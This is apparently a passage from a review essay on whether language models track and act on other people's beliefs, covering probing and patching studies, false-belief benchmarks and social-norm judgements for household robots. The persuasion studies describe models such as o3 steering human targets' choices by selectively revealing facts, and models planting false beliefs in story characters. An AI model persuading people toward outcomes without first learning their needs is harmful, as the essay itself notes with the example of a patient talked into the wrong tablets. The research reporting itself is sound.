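In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on prediction alone produces this kind of tracking. They paired simple automata, machines with two or three hidden states, so that each machine's output influenced what the other did next. They then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the outputs without ever giving it the hidden states, which correspond to *m*. In theory, the probabilities p(*m* | *c*) summarize everything in the history that helps predict what comes next.

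Ehrlich and colleagues used two common methods, probing and patching. A probe is a simple formula fitted to estimate some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The probes recovered the probabilities for each automaton almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes. When they replaced the network's estimate for one automaton with an estimate from a different sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what an exact calculation would give after the same swap.

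So the network had learned to track the hidden state of each automaton separately and used this information, although its training rewarded only correct predictions. The result did not hold for every pair. Patching worked less well with one other type of automaton, and in one case it moved the prediction further from the target. Tracking was also harder when part of the exchange was missing. In a further test, an exact predictor needed to keep 8 numbers when it received both automata's outputs but about 22 when it received only one's. A robot that sees only half of what happens between two people faces a similar difficulty. But three-state automata are much simpler than people, and a language model learns from far messier data.

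### Beliefs inside language models

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied probes to two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and fitted probes to predict whether it was true in reality and whether it was true according to Noor. They fitted these to each attention head, a component that moves information between words:

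*ŷ* = σ(*xW* + *b*)

Here *x* is the head's activations, *W* and *b* are the fitted numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. In Mistral-7B, many heads' activations predicted what was really in the pitcher. Most heads gave no information about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for the character, false in reality". This changed the models' answers about what the character believed or would do:

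| Model and question | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, belief | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| Mistral-7B, action | 92% → 88% | 30% → 41% | 26% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-7B, action | 77% → 75% | 48% → 60% | 31% → 39% |

Pushing in random directions made little difference. The last column is the most informative, because a model that always assumed people were mistaken would do well in the column before it. By that measure, Mistral-7B improved a lot on belief questions, while DeepSeek-7B mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. The gains on action questions, which matter more to a robot, were modest. Still, a direction found using belief questions also raised Mistral-7B's score on action questions, from 26% to 33% for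 both versions. This is some evidence that one internal state contributes to several kinds of answer.

Later work examined how a model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from 2024, using stories in which, say, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that the model answers a question about Carla's belief roughly as follows:

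1. As it processes the story, it labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance, and stores the matching character and object labels together with the drink.
2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink, in this case "second drink".
3. It uses that label to look up the word "coffee".

The best evidence for these steps is an answer that neither story would normally produce. The researchers patched in activations from another story, in which the order was reversed and the drink in question was tea. With activations from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so those activations already contained the word itself. With activations from somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer". Those layers evidently held a reference to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the original story.

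Prakash and colleagues also added sentences saying whether Bob could observe Carla. When he couldn't, the model answered that his belief about what was in her cup was unknown. Patching in activations from a story where he could see her changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in her cup. This shows that the model was using information about who could see whom, as the kitchen case requires. But the main experiments used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so they explain its correct answers but don't measure how often it gives them.

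Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, took more care to rule out shortcuts. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The order varies, so repeating the last colour doesn't work. Changing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases.

Steele and colleagues found that the model stores the believed colour in one small part of its activations, whether the text states the belief or the model must infer it from what Carol saw. The two cues therefore produce largely the same internal state, as Whiten's criterion requires. A separate part, active when the model reads the question, selects between belief and reality. When they removed the part that selects belief from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero. Removing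 a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

When the prompt ended neutrally, with "The cup is", the models mostly gave the real colour. A model can therefore track someone's belief and still answer from reality because the prompt doesn't call for the belief. A planner told only to choose the robot's next action could fail in the same way. Steele and colleagues didn't test this, since their prompts called for a property of an object, usually its colour, and never for an action.

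The mechanism isn't specific to minds. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report that smaller models use much the same mechanism to separate a cup's real colour from its colour in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. This may disappoint someone who requires a dedicated capacity for understanding minds, but it makes little difference for a robot, provided that the information affects its choice of action.

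### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can read a fact from a model's activations even if the model never uses that fact. The text includes whether Noor saw the swap, so a network that merely passes the text along will also carry that information. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' set-ups, a probe reached an R² of at least 0.83 on an untrained network with random weights.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a clear example. They trained tiny networks to complete strings of nested brackets. After "([{", the next closing bracket has to be "}", and to predict this a network needs information about which bracket opened last, but not how many are open. Probes could read the number of open brackets from the activations fairly well, but removing that signal did not reduce accuracy at all on the harder versions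 of the task. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the signal helps the network form that link, so calling it "unused" would be slightly too strong.

Similar gaps appear in the belief experiments. Probes could read the character's belief in Mistral-7B, but when Zhu and colleagues pushed the model only along the direction for that belief, its accuracy on false beliefs fell from 33% to 30%. They suspect that a stronger signal about reality drowned out the belief signal. Steele and colleagues could tell with perfect accuracy, from activations at the colour word, whether the text presented the colour as a belief or as reality. But the part of those activations that controlled the answer affected belief and reality questions about equally, so it did not select between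 them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's representation of reality is fairly stable, but its representation of other people's beliefs changes with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't matter.

Interventions are therefore better evidence than probes alone. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that does this kind of research, identified attention heads involved in answering questions about other people's beliefs. Masking these heads disrupted the answers, and the disruption grew during training as the model got better at such questions.

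None of these experiments examined the internals of a planner while it was choosing a robot's action, but some of their methods would transfer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) studies two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by blocking the question and answer from drawing directly on one paragraph of the story. The paragraph counts as critical if blocking it makes the original answer less than about 37% as probable as before. An engineer with access to a planner's weights could block the sentence that says the woman was out in the same way. If "tell her it is in the cabinet" stayed as probable, the planner might be proposing that action for everyone, whether or not they had been out, although the information could also have reached the answer through later sentences.

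### What a separate estimate still adds

Even if a planner implicitly tracks beliefs and uses them, a separate belief estimate, like the one inverse planning produces, would be easier to inspect. Reading an implicit estimate requires a probe, labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the largest models generally don't provide.

An implicit estimate is also harder to correct. If the woman says that she watched the move, software can change one stated probability without changing anything else. Steering activations is less precise. The steering that helped Mistral-7B with false beliefs also lowered its accuracy on true ones by ten percentage points. But changing a stated estimate helps only if the robot uses it to choose its action, so asking a planner afterwards what the woman believed isn't enough. Steele and colleagues, in their study of paintings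 and hypotheticals, could change what a model inferred from a fact separately from how it reported that fact.

A separate estimate also helps a robot to decide when a question is worth asking. Imagine two kitchens in which a planner gives a probability of 0.5 each to telling the woman about the cabinet and to holding the drawer open. In one kitchen, the robot was elsewhere during the move and doesn't know whether she saw it. In the other, it knows that she did, but sensible people would disagree about whether a reminder is welcome. Asking "Did you see where your medicine went?" settles the matter only in the first kitchen. In terms of entropy, the measure of uncertainty that BALI uses,

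*H*(*a* | *c*) = *I*(*a*; *m* | *c*) + *H*(*a* | *m*, *c*)

The left-hand side is the robot's uncertainty about the correct action *a*. The first term on the right is the part that knowing her mental state would remove, and the second is the part that would remain. The total is one bit in both kitchens, but it comes entirely from the first term in the first kitchen and entirely from the second term in the other. The robot can't tell which from the planner's two probabilities. The planner could instead predict her possible replies and check whether each would change its choice. That takes extra calls to the model, and predicting a reply such as "No, where is it?" is already close to estimating what she believes.

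The remaining argument is that assumptions about how people's minds work let a robot learn from less data. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, tested this in a driving simulation. Trucks block the lanes ahead of a robot car, and the best solution is to merge in front of a simulated driver, who will slow down to make room. The researchers compared three ways of learning to do this:

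- The theory-of-mind method learns a reward function for the driver, as Sadigh and colleagues' car did, with features such as making progress and avoiding collisions.
- The black-box method trains a neural network to predict the driver's movements, with no assumption about why she makes them.
- The model-free method learns the robot's own actions by trial and error, without predicting the driver at all.

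The first two methods began with data on a driver alone on the road. The robot using the theory-of-mind method merged in front of her before it had any data on interaction, because the method's assumption that drivers avoid collisions implied that she would brake. The black-box method predicted that she would carry on, so the robot waited for her to pass. It therefore never saw her make room, and more driving didn't help. The black-box method matched the theory-of-mind method only when the researchers gave it examples from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free method used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

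In that test, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the theory-of-mind method assumed. Swamy and colleagues then changed her, for example by giving her blind spots, making her plan only one step ahead, or having her try to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind method still performed better at first, and the black-box method caught up in most cases but never overtook it. The theory-of-mind method also generally performed better when the researchers tested already trained models on the changed drivers.

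Some of the theory-of-mind method's success was luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged. The error happened to help because the robot's planner looked only a short way ahead and would otherwise have been too cautious. Swamy and colleagues expect a black-box method to do better eventually if it has enough of the right data, and they stress that they tested one task with hypothetical drivers. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) has since found, similarly, that how closely a model imitated people was a poor guide to how well a robot trained with it performed, both in highway driving and in handing over objects.

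The theory-of-mind method's lower data requirement is also a weaker argument against today's language models than against the black-box network of 2019. That network was trained only on data from a lone driver, so it had no way to learn that people brake for a merging car. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of people making room for one another, so it starts with much of the knowledge that the theory-of-mind method got from its assumptions. That method estimated what a driver wanted, so its advantage is little evidence of how much less data a robot would need if it estimated a false belief.

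## Tests in which the right action depends on what someone believes or wants

The questions in the experiments on models' internal activity were mostly about what a character believed. A robot has to use a person's beliefs without being asked about them. In the kitchen, this can take four steps: noticing that the woman's view of the situation matters, inferring that she thinks her medicine is still in the drawer, predicting that she will keep searching there, and choosing a response, such as telling her about the cabinet. A planner might skip the middle two steps, and a model that does well on one step can fail on another.

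Wagner and colleagues point out that test questions usually reveal that someone's beliefs matter, so the model doesn't have to notice this itself. They checked this on two difficult benchmarks by asking models only how many layers of belief each question involved. "She thinks" is one layer, and "he thinks that she thinks" is two. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, so the difficulty of those benchmarks lies in the reasoning that follows. A robot may fail to notice that a belief matters, but it may also reason about beliefs when it doesn't need to. People who cooperate can often rely on shared norms, and Wagner and colleagues warn that reading too much into a cooperative partner's behaviour can lead to false suspicions.

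### Choosing whom to help

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) turned about 500 false-belief stories into decisions about whom to help. In one story, Owen thinks a suit is in the cupboard, but Nathan moved it to a basket after Owen left. In the original benchmark, ToMi, the question is where Owen will look. Zhou and colleagues added that both men plan to use the suit soon, and asked the models which man they would most want to help by giving him information. The correct answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows where the suit is.

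| | Where will he look? | Whom would you help? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| PaLM 2, large | 87% | 30% |
| PaLM 2, small | 87% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| Guessing | 50% | 26% |
| People | 100% | 90% |

Twenty people judged about 80 of the stories. The 90% figure for people is strict because it counts only the stories on which at least 19 of them agreed. Two of the models did worse than guessing, which suggests they were following a wrong rule rather than choosing at random.

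To find out what was going wrong, Zhou and colleagues gave the models hints. Spelling out background assumptions, for instance that both containers were in the same room, made little difference. Stating that Owen would look in the cupboard helped a lot. So did a hint that the useful information was about an object's location, even though it didn't mention anyone's belief. The models could apparently work out what Owen thought, but didn't recognize that it was relevant to the decision.

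A robot can't count on such hints, so Zhou and colleagues also tried a general prompt called Foresee and Reflect. It has the model predict what is likely to happen next, then consider which available actions would help the characters with any difficulties it foresees. This raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%, while prompts to reason step by step brought no significant improvement. Both halves of the prompt were necessary, and wrong predictions in the first half led to worse choices in the second.

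The prompt uses the language model as a model of human behavior by having it predict what people will do before it chooses an action. It doesn't have to state what anyone believes. If it predicts that Owen will open the cupboard and find nothing, it has enough information to choose him. GPT-4 still scored well below humans, even though it only had to choose between two named people. A household robot would first have to detect that someone needed help.

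### How a robot's behaviour looks to someone else

A robot also has to consider how people see its actions. Before it drives off, the one-armed robot Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch, which may look pointless to a visitor who doesn't know why. A planner could anticipate this by prompting a language model to predict how the visitor would perceive the movement.

*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested language models on 20 situations. The models judged whether a person watching a robot would find its behaviour expected, whether the behaviour would reveal the robot's goal or plan, or whether it would conceal the goal. A study with 100 people confirmed that people without special training could answer these questions. The late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also did very well.

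The researchers then made changes that shouldn't affect the answer. In one scene, Fetch picks up a block and steps to its left, which shows the observer which of two places it is heading for. The changed scene adds a label on the robot's head that reads "Not a Legible robot", in print too small for the observer to read. The label can't influence her, but its text is in the model's prompt. Changes like this made both models fail badly. Verma and colleagues also ran a version with a real Fetch robot to confirm that the changes would not affect human observers.

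They conclude that the models' theory of mind is an illusion. The results do show that these two models confused what was in their prompt with what the observer could perceive, which is a serious fault in a component meant to stand in for the observer. But the label is an odd detail for a short text, and writers usually include details because they matter, so a model trained on their writing has some reason to give it weight. A robot's planner, however, has to be able to ignore the many irrelevant details in a camera image. Both models are now several generations old, so their failure is weak evidence about a planner built in late 2026.

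### Knowing what Mary knows

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether models can infer what someone believes and whether they can predict what that person will do because of it. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models answer three questions, each with two possible answers. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable?

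The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to work out for itself that nobody can see into a closed can. Gu and colleagues generated 3,600 stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted. They also report that people answer more consistently across the three kinds of question than the models do. These are the results for six of the 21 models in the current version of the study:

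| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Newer models no longer fail to infer what Mary knows, but the other two failures persisted at least up to GPT-5 (2025), which did worse on both than o1-preview (2024).

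One of GPT-4o's mistakes was to assume that a person knew what it knew. In the test, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that he would keep a safe distance and call animal control, instead of offering to help her carry it. When the researchers had it reason step by step, it considered what he would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and gave the same answer. A robot makes the same mistake if it expects the woman in the kitchen to go to the cabinet because her medicine is there, even if she doesn't know that.

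The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the person in every story is unaware of the problem and a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100%. Likewise, "reasonable" is always the right answer to the last question, so scores far below 50% suggest that the models consistently answer a different question, perhaps whether buying mouldy food is a good idea. The test would be more informative if each story were paired with one in which Mary has already looked inside the can, as in the two versions of the moved medicine.

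Gu and colleagues added to the prompt the model's own answer about whether Mary was aware, then asked the other questions again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what she would do and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether it was reasonable. GPT-4o's scores on the same two questions rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and from 15.3% to 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped.

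This is good evidence that writing down a specific belief can help a model use it, even when the same model supplied the belief. Writing down an estimate probably helps only when it is accurate, though. GPT-4o's answers about awareness are nearly always right, but its written guesses about goals were of little use to the household helper that Zhang and colleagues simulated.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) studied how much of this gap smaller models could close. Llama-3.1-8B recognized the character's state of mind in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but predicted the behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question with its answer brought it to 69.7%. Giving the model answered examples in the prompt worked about as well for behaviour (66.0%),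 but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

Saxena and colleagues also found that the gap depends on the test. On the OpenToM benchmark it was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on DynToM one model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them. Scores on the same test also differ between studies. Gu and colleagues reported 38.5% and 54.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on the behaviour and judgement questions, while Saxena and colleagues reported 28.9% and 26.2%, probably because the two teams obtained the model's answers in different ways. A ten-point difference between two models tested in separate studies therefore means little.

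### Finding out what someone knows and wants

In all these tests, the story contains all the information the model needs about the person, whereas a robot that meets a stranger often has to find it out. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents a game called MindGames that separates finding out what someone knows and wants from using that information to persuade them.

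A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged three things, such as a school's costs, its pupils' choice of food and animal suffering. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. In the main version, the target is a bot with assigned preferences. It adds up the effects it knows according to those preferences and picks the proposal with the highest total. If two are tied, it keeps the one it preferred earlier.

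Suppose the bot gives a point for each improvement and takes one away for each loss. It knows from the start that plan C is better for animals. It doesn't know that A saves money, that C limits the pupils' choice, or that B both saves money and widens their choice. The persuader wants A. In this invented example, the totals are:

| What the bot knows | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
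| What it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A saves money | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A saves money and C limits choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to choose which facts to reveal, because praising A isn't enough and revealing everything leads the bot to B. The right choice depends on the bot's preferences. If the bot didn't care about money, the two facts that worked in the example would leave all three plans tied at zero, and it would stay with C.

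In the Revealed condition, the persuader can see what the bot knows and values, and only has to work out which facts to mention. In the Hidden condition, the persuader has to ask. The bot answers honestly but never volunteers information, and rhetoric has no effect on it. The software prevents the persuader from giving false information.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two hurt and five don't matter. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins if both helpful facts come out and neither harmful one does:

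P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The factor in front is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful facts are then among those revealed. The result peaks at 7.5%, at six facts. Moore and colleagues used a higher figure, 10%, as their threshold for chance.

The study tested 124 people and five language models, with about 200 games per condition for people and for each model. People won 29% of Hidden games and 22% of Revealed games, a difference that wasn't significant. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, won 78% of Revealed games. In Hidden games, its win rate was 11 percentage points below people's and not reliably above chance. So it was far better than people at working out which facts would change the bot's choice, but worse when it had to learn about the bot first.

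The transcripts show why. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. Once the bot has too much information, it chooses the proposal that best fits its preferences, and no further message can change that choice. People's success rate rose from zero after the first message to 29% by the eighth, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

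Moore and colleagues then changed the Hidden game to encourage questions, with 20 games per variant. When the prompt included an example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60% of the time. When it had to choose explicitly on each turn whether to ask or reveal something, it won 80%, about as often as when it could see the bot's preferences. It could evidently use the answers but seldom asked the questions, which is a failure of the noticing step that Wagner and colleagues describe. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked many more questions in the variants but didn't win more often, even though in some cases their questions covered everything they needed to know in every game.

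The human scores are not a high standard. Some people won every game and others never won. Players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully take in the instructions.

### The same strategy with people

A bot that never volunteers anything is an unusual conversation partner. In a follow-up, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested a newer OpenAI model, o3, on the bot and on people. In one experiment, human targets played a role with assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing well by those preferences. In another, they acted on their own views, which the researchers estimated with a survey. These are the percentages of games that the persuaders won:

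| Target | Hidden, human persuader | Hidden, o3 | Revealed, human persuader | Revealed, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People in a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 had the same weakness as o1-preview, but its scores with human targets didn't show it. In the Hidden condition, o3 won at least as often as human persuaders did, although its lead wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. In the Revealed condition, its lead was significant in both.

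When o3 faced people playing a role and couldn't see their preferences, it still asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted, and revealed 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that if the bot had been responding in the same conversations, o3 would have won only 2% of them. Human persuaders would also have won only 2%, compared with the 34% they won against people.

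Several things made people easier to persuade than the bot. They seem to have volunteered information that the bot gave only on request. When proposals were tied, the bot kept its earlier choice, whereas a person could go along with the persuader and be no worse off. Persuaders could also change what people cared about, especially when the targets were acting on their own views. Poor judgement by the targets doesn't explain the difference, because in the role-playing experiment their choices were never worse than the bot's by the assigned preferences, and in 19% of games they were better.

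The human experiments are much less precise than those with the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of the 413 games in the first human experiment and 224 of the 422 in the second because the target's initial choice didn't match their preferences. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games.

The results support part of Jung's argument that understanding between people comes largely from coordination. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions when a person played the target (1.6 per game) than when the bot did (6.1). If people routinely supply what their partner needs to know, a robot can often do well without investigating what they know and want. The same seems to have happened in the block-building study with hidden goals.

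But people don't volunteer everything. A patient may not mention an allergy because she assumes the robot has her records, or because she doesn't know it matters. A robot that talks as much and asks as little as o3 could persuade her to take the wrong tablets. The persuader in the game succeeds by getting the outcome it wants, whereas a good helper would first find out what the patient needs. The bot experiment suggests that o3 was bad at doing this without being prompted.

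Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive strategies, while people can also use a causal model of how someone's beliefs and desires lead to a choice. They acknowledge other explanations for its failure with the bot, including difficulty planning over several turns or keeping track of information, and the bot's unnatural way of talking. The low number of questions shows that o3 didn't do enough to fill the gaps in what it knew, but it may still have had an internal representation of what the target believed.

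### Acting on beliefs in 2026

The gap that Zhou and colleagues found between answering a question about a belief and acting on it has narrowed, and may have closed on one kind of task. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models bring about particular beliefs by controlling what characters witness. For example, a model can give a character a false belief about where an object is by letting her see it in one place, sending her out of the room and then moving it. The harder tasks combined up to three goals and included beliefs about other people's beliefs.

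Slater and colleagues gave 600 of these tasks to six models and to 40 people, who used a click-and-drag version. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the people, although its results varied more across settings such as a hospital or a hotel. The people had first passed two simple practice tasks, so they weren't a random sample. Both the people and the models were less successful at creating false beliefs than true ones.

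Each task also had a version in which the model only answered questions about a finished story. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it only answered questions. Slater and colleagues couldn't confirm any such difference for GPT-5. But the instructions named the beliefs that the model had to create, so it didn't have to notice that beliefs mattered. The model also directed everything the characters did, which is much easier than dealing with people who act on their own.

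Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, put models in a simulated 3D household where each agent had private information, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. In a typical task, one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs on, but another has to put it there. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that poor navigation or handling of objects wouldn't explain the failures. At the end of each run, they also asked the agents what their partners knew. These are the average success rates for four of the seven models:

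| Model | Standard tasks, acting | Standard tasks, answering | Hard tasks, acting | Hard tasks, answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

No model succeeded at any of the hard tasks in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. The results on the standard tasks don't support such a general conclusion, since both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. The hard tasks also exaggerate the gap between answering and acting because of how the researchers produced them. They had a program write new tasks using examples, 90% of which were tasks that models had already failed. This selects for situations in which models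 act badly, whether or not they can answer the questions.

The individual failures are more useful to someone designing a robot. The researchers examined 40 of them and traced 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven cases, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but shared it only after the partner had guessed wrong. A robot makes the same kind of mistake if it knows where the medicine is, and may know that the woman doesn't, but mentions the cabinet only after she has emptied three drawers. In four cases, an agent wasted scarce messages, for instance by writing to someone it couldn't reach.

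GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these scores may understate what a current robot could do. The agents' partners were also AI agents. A person in the same household might have asked which cabinet was right before putting anything down, which would have prevented some of the failures.

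## The difference between a likely action and an appropriate one

A robot can work out what someone believes, act on it, and still behave inappropriately. Suppose a woman is searching a kitchen drawer for her medicine, which the robot knows is in the cabinet. A colleague is sitting at the table, and she has never told him that she takes any medicine. His presence doesn't change what she believes or what she needs to know, but telling her aloud would reveal something private. The robot should tell her quietly or wait until he has left.

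A language model might well propose the announcement, because most people would say something like it to someone searching a drawer. Whether that makes it the right thing to say depends on the standard used to judge it.

### Four standards that can disagree

People judge actions by at least four standards, and each needs a different kind of check:

- What people usually do. A researcher could watch many people in the same situation and count.
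- What observers approve of. This takes ratings from people who see the action or read about it.
- What the norm of the place requires. The people who run or share the place decide this, and it applies even if most visitors ignore it.
- What serves this person. This depends on her own needs and wishes, which may differ from everyone else's.

The four usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse. But suppose most visitors to a hospital ward walk past the hand gel and nobody there minds. A robot that goes from bed to bed without cleaning its gripper is doing the usual thing but breaking the ward's rule. Or suppose a man is struggling to get out of a chair. Most people would offer him an arm, onlookers would approve, and no rule forbids it. But if he is recovering from an operation and his physiotherapist wants him to practise standing up alone, the help sets him back.

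It isn't always clear what serves someone. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) describe a robot nurse caring for an older man with high blood pressure. He asks for a second cup of coffee, and the robot gives him tea. Tea may be better for his health, but he asked for coffee, and counting what nurses usually do wouldn't settle whether his health or his request matters more.

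A test of social behaviour normally covers only one or two of these standards. For example, the MANNERS-DB ratings, which GPT-3.5 predicted fairly well, measure approval, while a robot constitution states norms. Doing well by one standard is therefore limited evidence of doing well by the others.

### Common in text and common in life

A next-action planner's probabilities measure how text is likely to continue. This can differ from what people usually do, because people rarely write about the times when somebody noticed a minor offence and kept walking.

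*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 871 people about how others would and should react to 450 everyday breaches of social norms, such as wearing a friend's underwear. In these answers, strangers did nothing 60% of the time and confronted the person 8% of the time, compared with 22% and 35% for family and close friends. People also expected a good deal of gossip but didn't think it was the right response.

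Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted that observers would punish in many cases where people expected no punishment. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The larger commercial models did, however, shift towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger.

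Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain too much outrage and too little everyday restraint, or that later training may reward decisive answers. They didn't test either explanation. Their human data are also expectations, not records of behaviour, and people may overestimate how often others punish. If so, the models are even further from ordinary behaviour than the comparison suggests. This bias matters for a shop robot because it is a stranger to nearly everyone. If a man jumps the queue, a planner with this bias could have the robot challenge him when almost any human bystander would keep quiet.

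There is some older evidence that models also drift from what is usual towards what is ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. They measured the drift as

drift = (average − answer) / (average − ideal)

Drift is 0 if the spontaneous answer equals the average and 1 if it equals the ideal. In one run, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours as the average time people spend watching television each day, 2 hours as the ideal, and 2.5 hours as its spontaneous answer, a drift of 0.67. On 24 of 36 topics, the spontaneous answer was on the ideal side of the average.

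That result is weaker than it looks. In the main test, 32 of the 36 answers were between 2 and 6 whatever the question, including an answer of 3.7 calories a day. Because the ideal number of lies or minutes late is zero, a habit of giving small numbers would often look like a drift towards the ideal. A further experiment is more convincing. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing", listed how many hours people spent on it, and graded each number. GPT-4's answers shifted towards the better grades, although it could not have learned anything about glubbing beforehand.

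When developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, they push the models further towards answers people approve of. So when Jung writes that language models predict the most plausible next action, "plausible" covers some mixture of what people do, what they write about and what they like to read. The probability alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### When a robot does what a person would do

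Even with a perfect record of human behaviour, a robot could choose an inappropriate action. A passer-by who finds a lost toddler may take her hand, but a machine with a strong metal gripper probably shouldn't. A guest who glances into an open bedroom while walking past forgets what was there, whereas a robot's camera may store the image.

People sometimes apply different standards to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota (2026) studied games in which one side decides how to split resources. When the other side had no say, people judged offers from machines less appropriate than offers from humans, but they didn't object to machines enforcing the norms. The study involved no robots, so it shows only that judgments of appropriateness can depend on who or what makes the decision.

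Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether language models detect such differences. They repeated three earlier studies of robots, giving the models the same situations and comparing the models' ratings with those of the original participants. The best model was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

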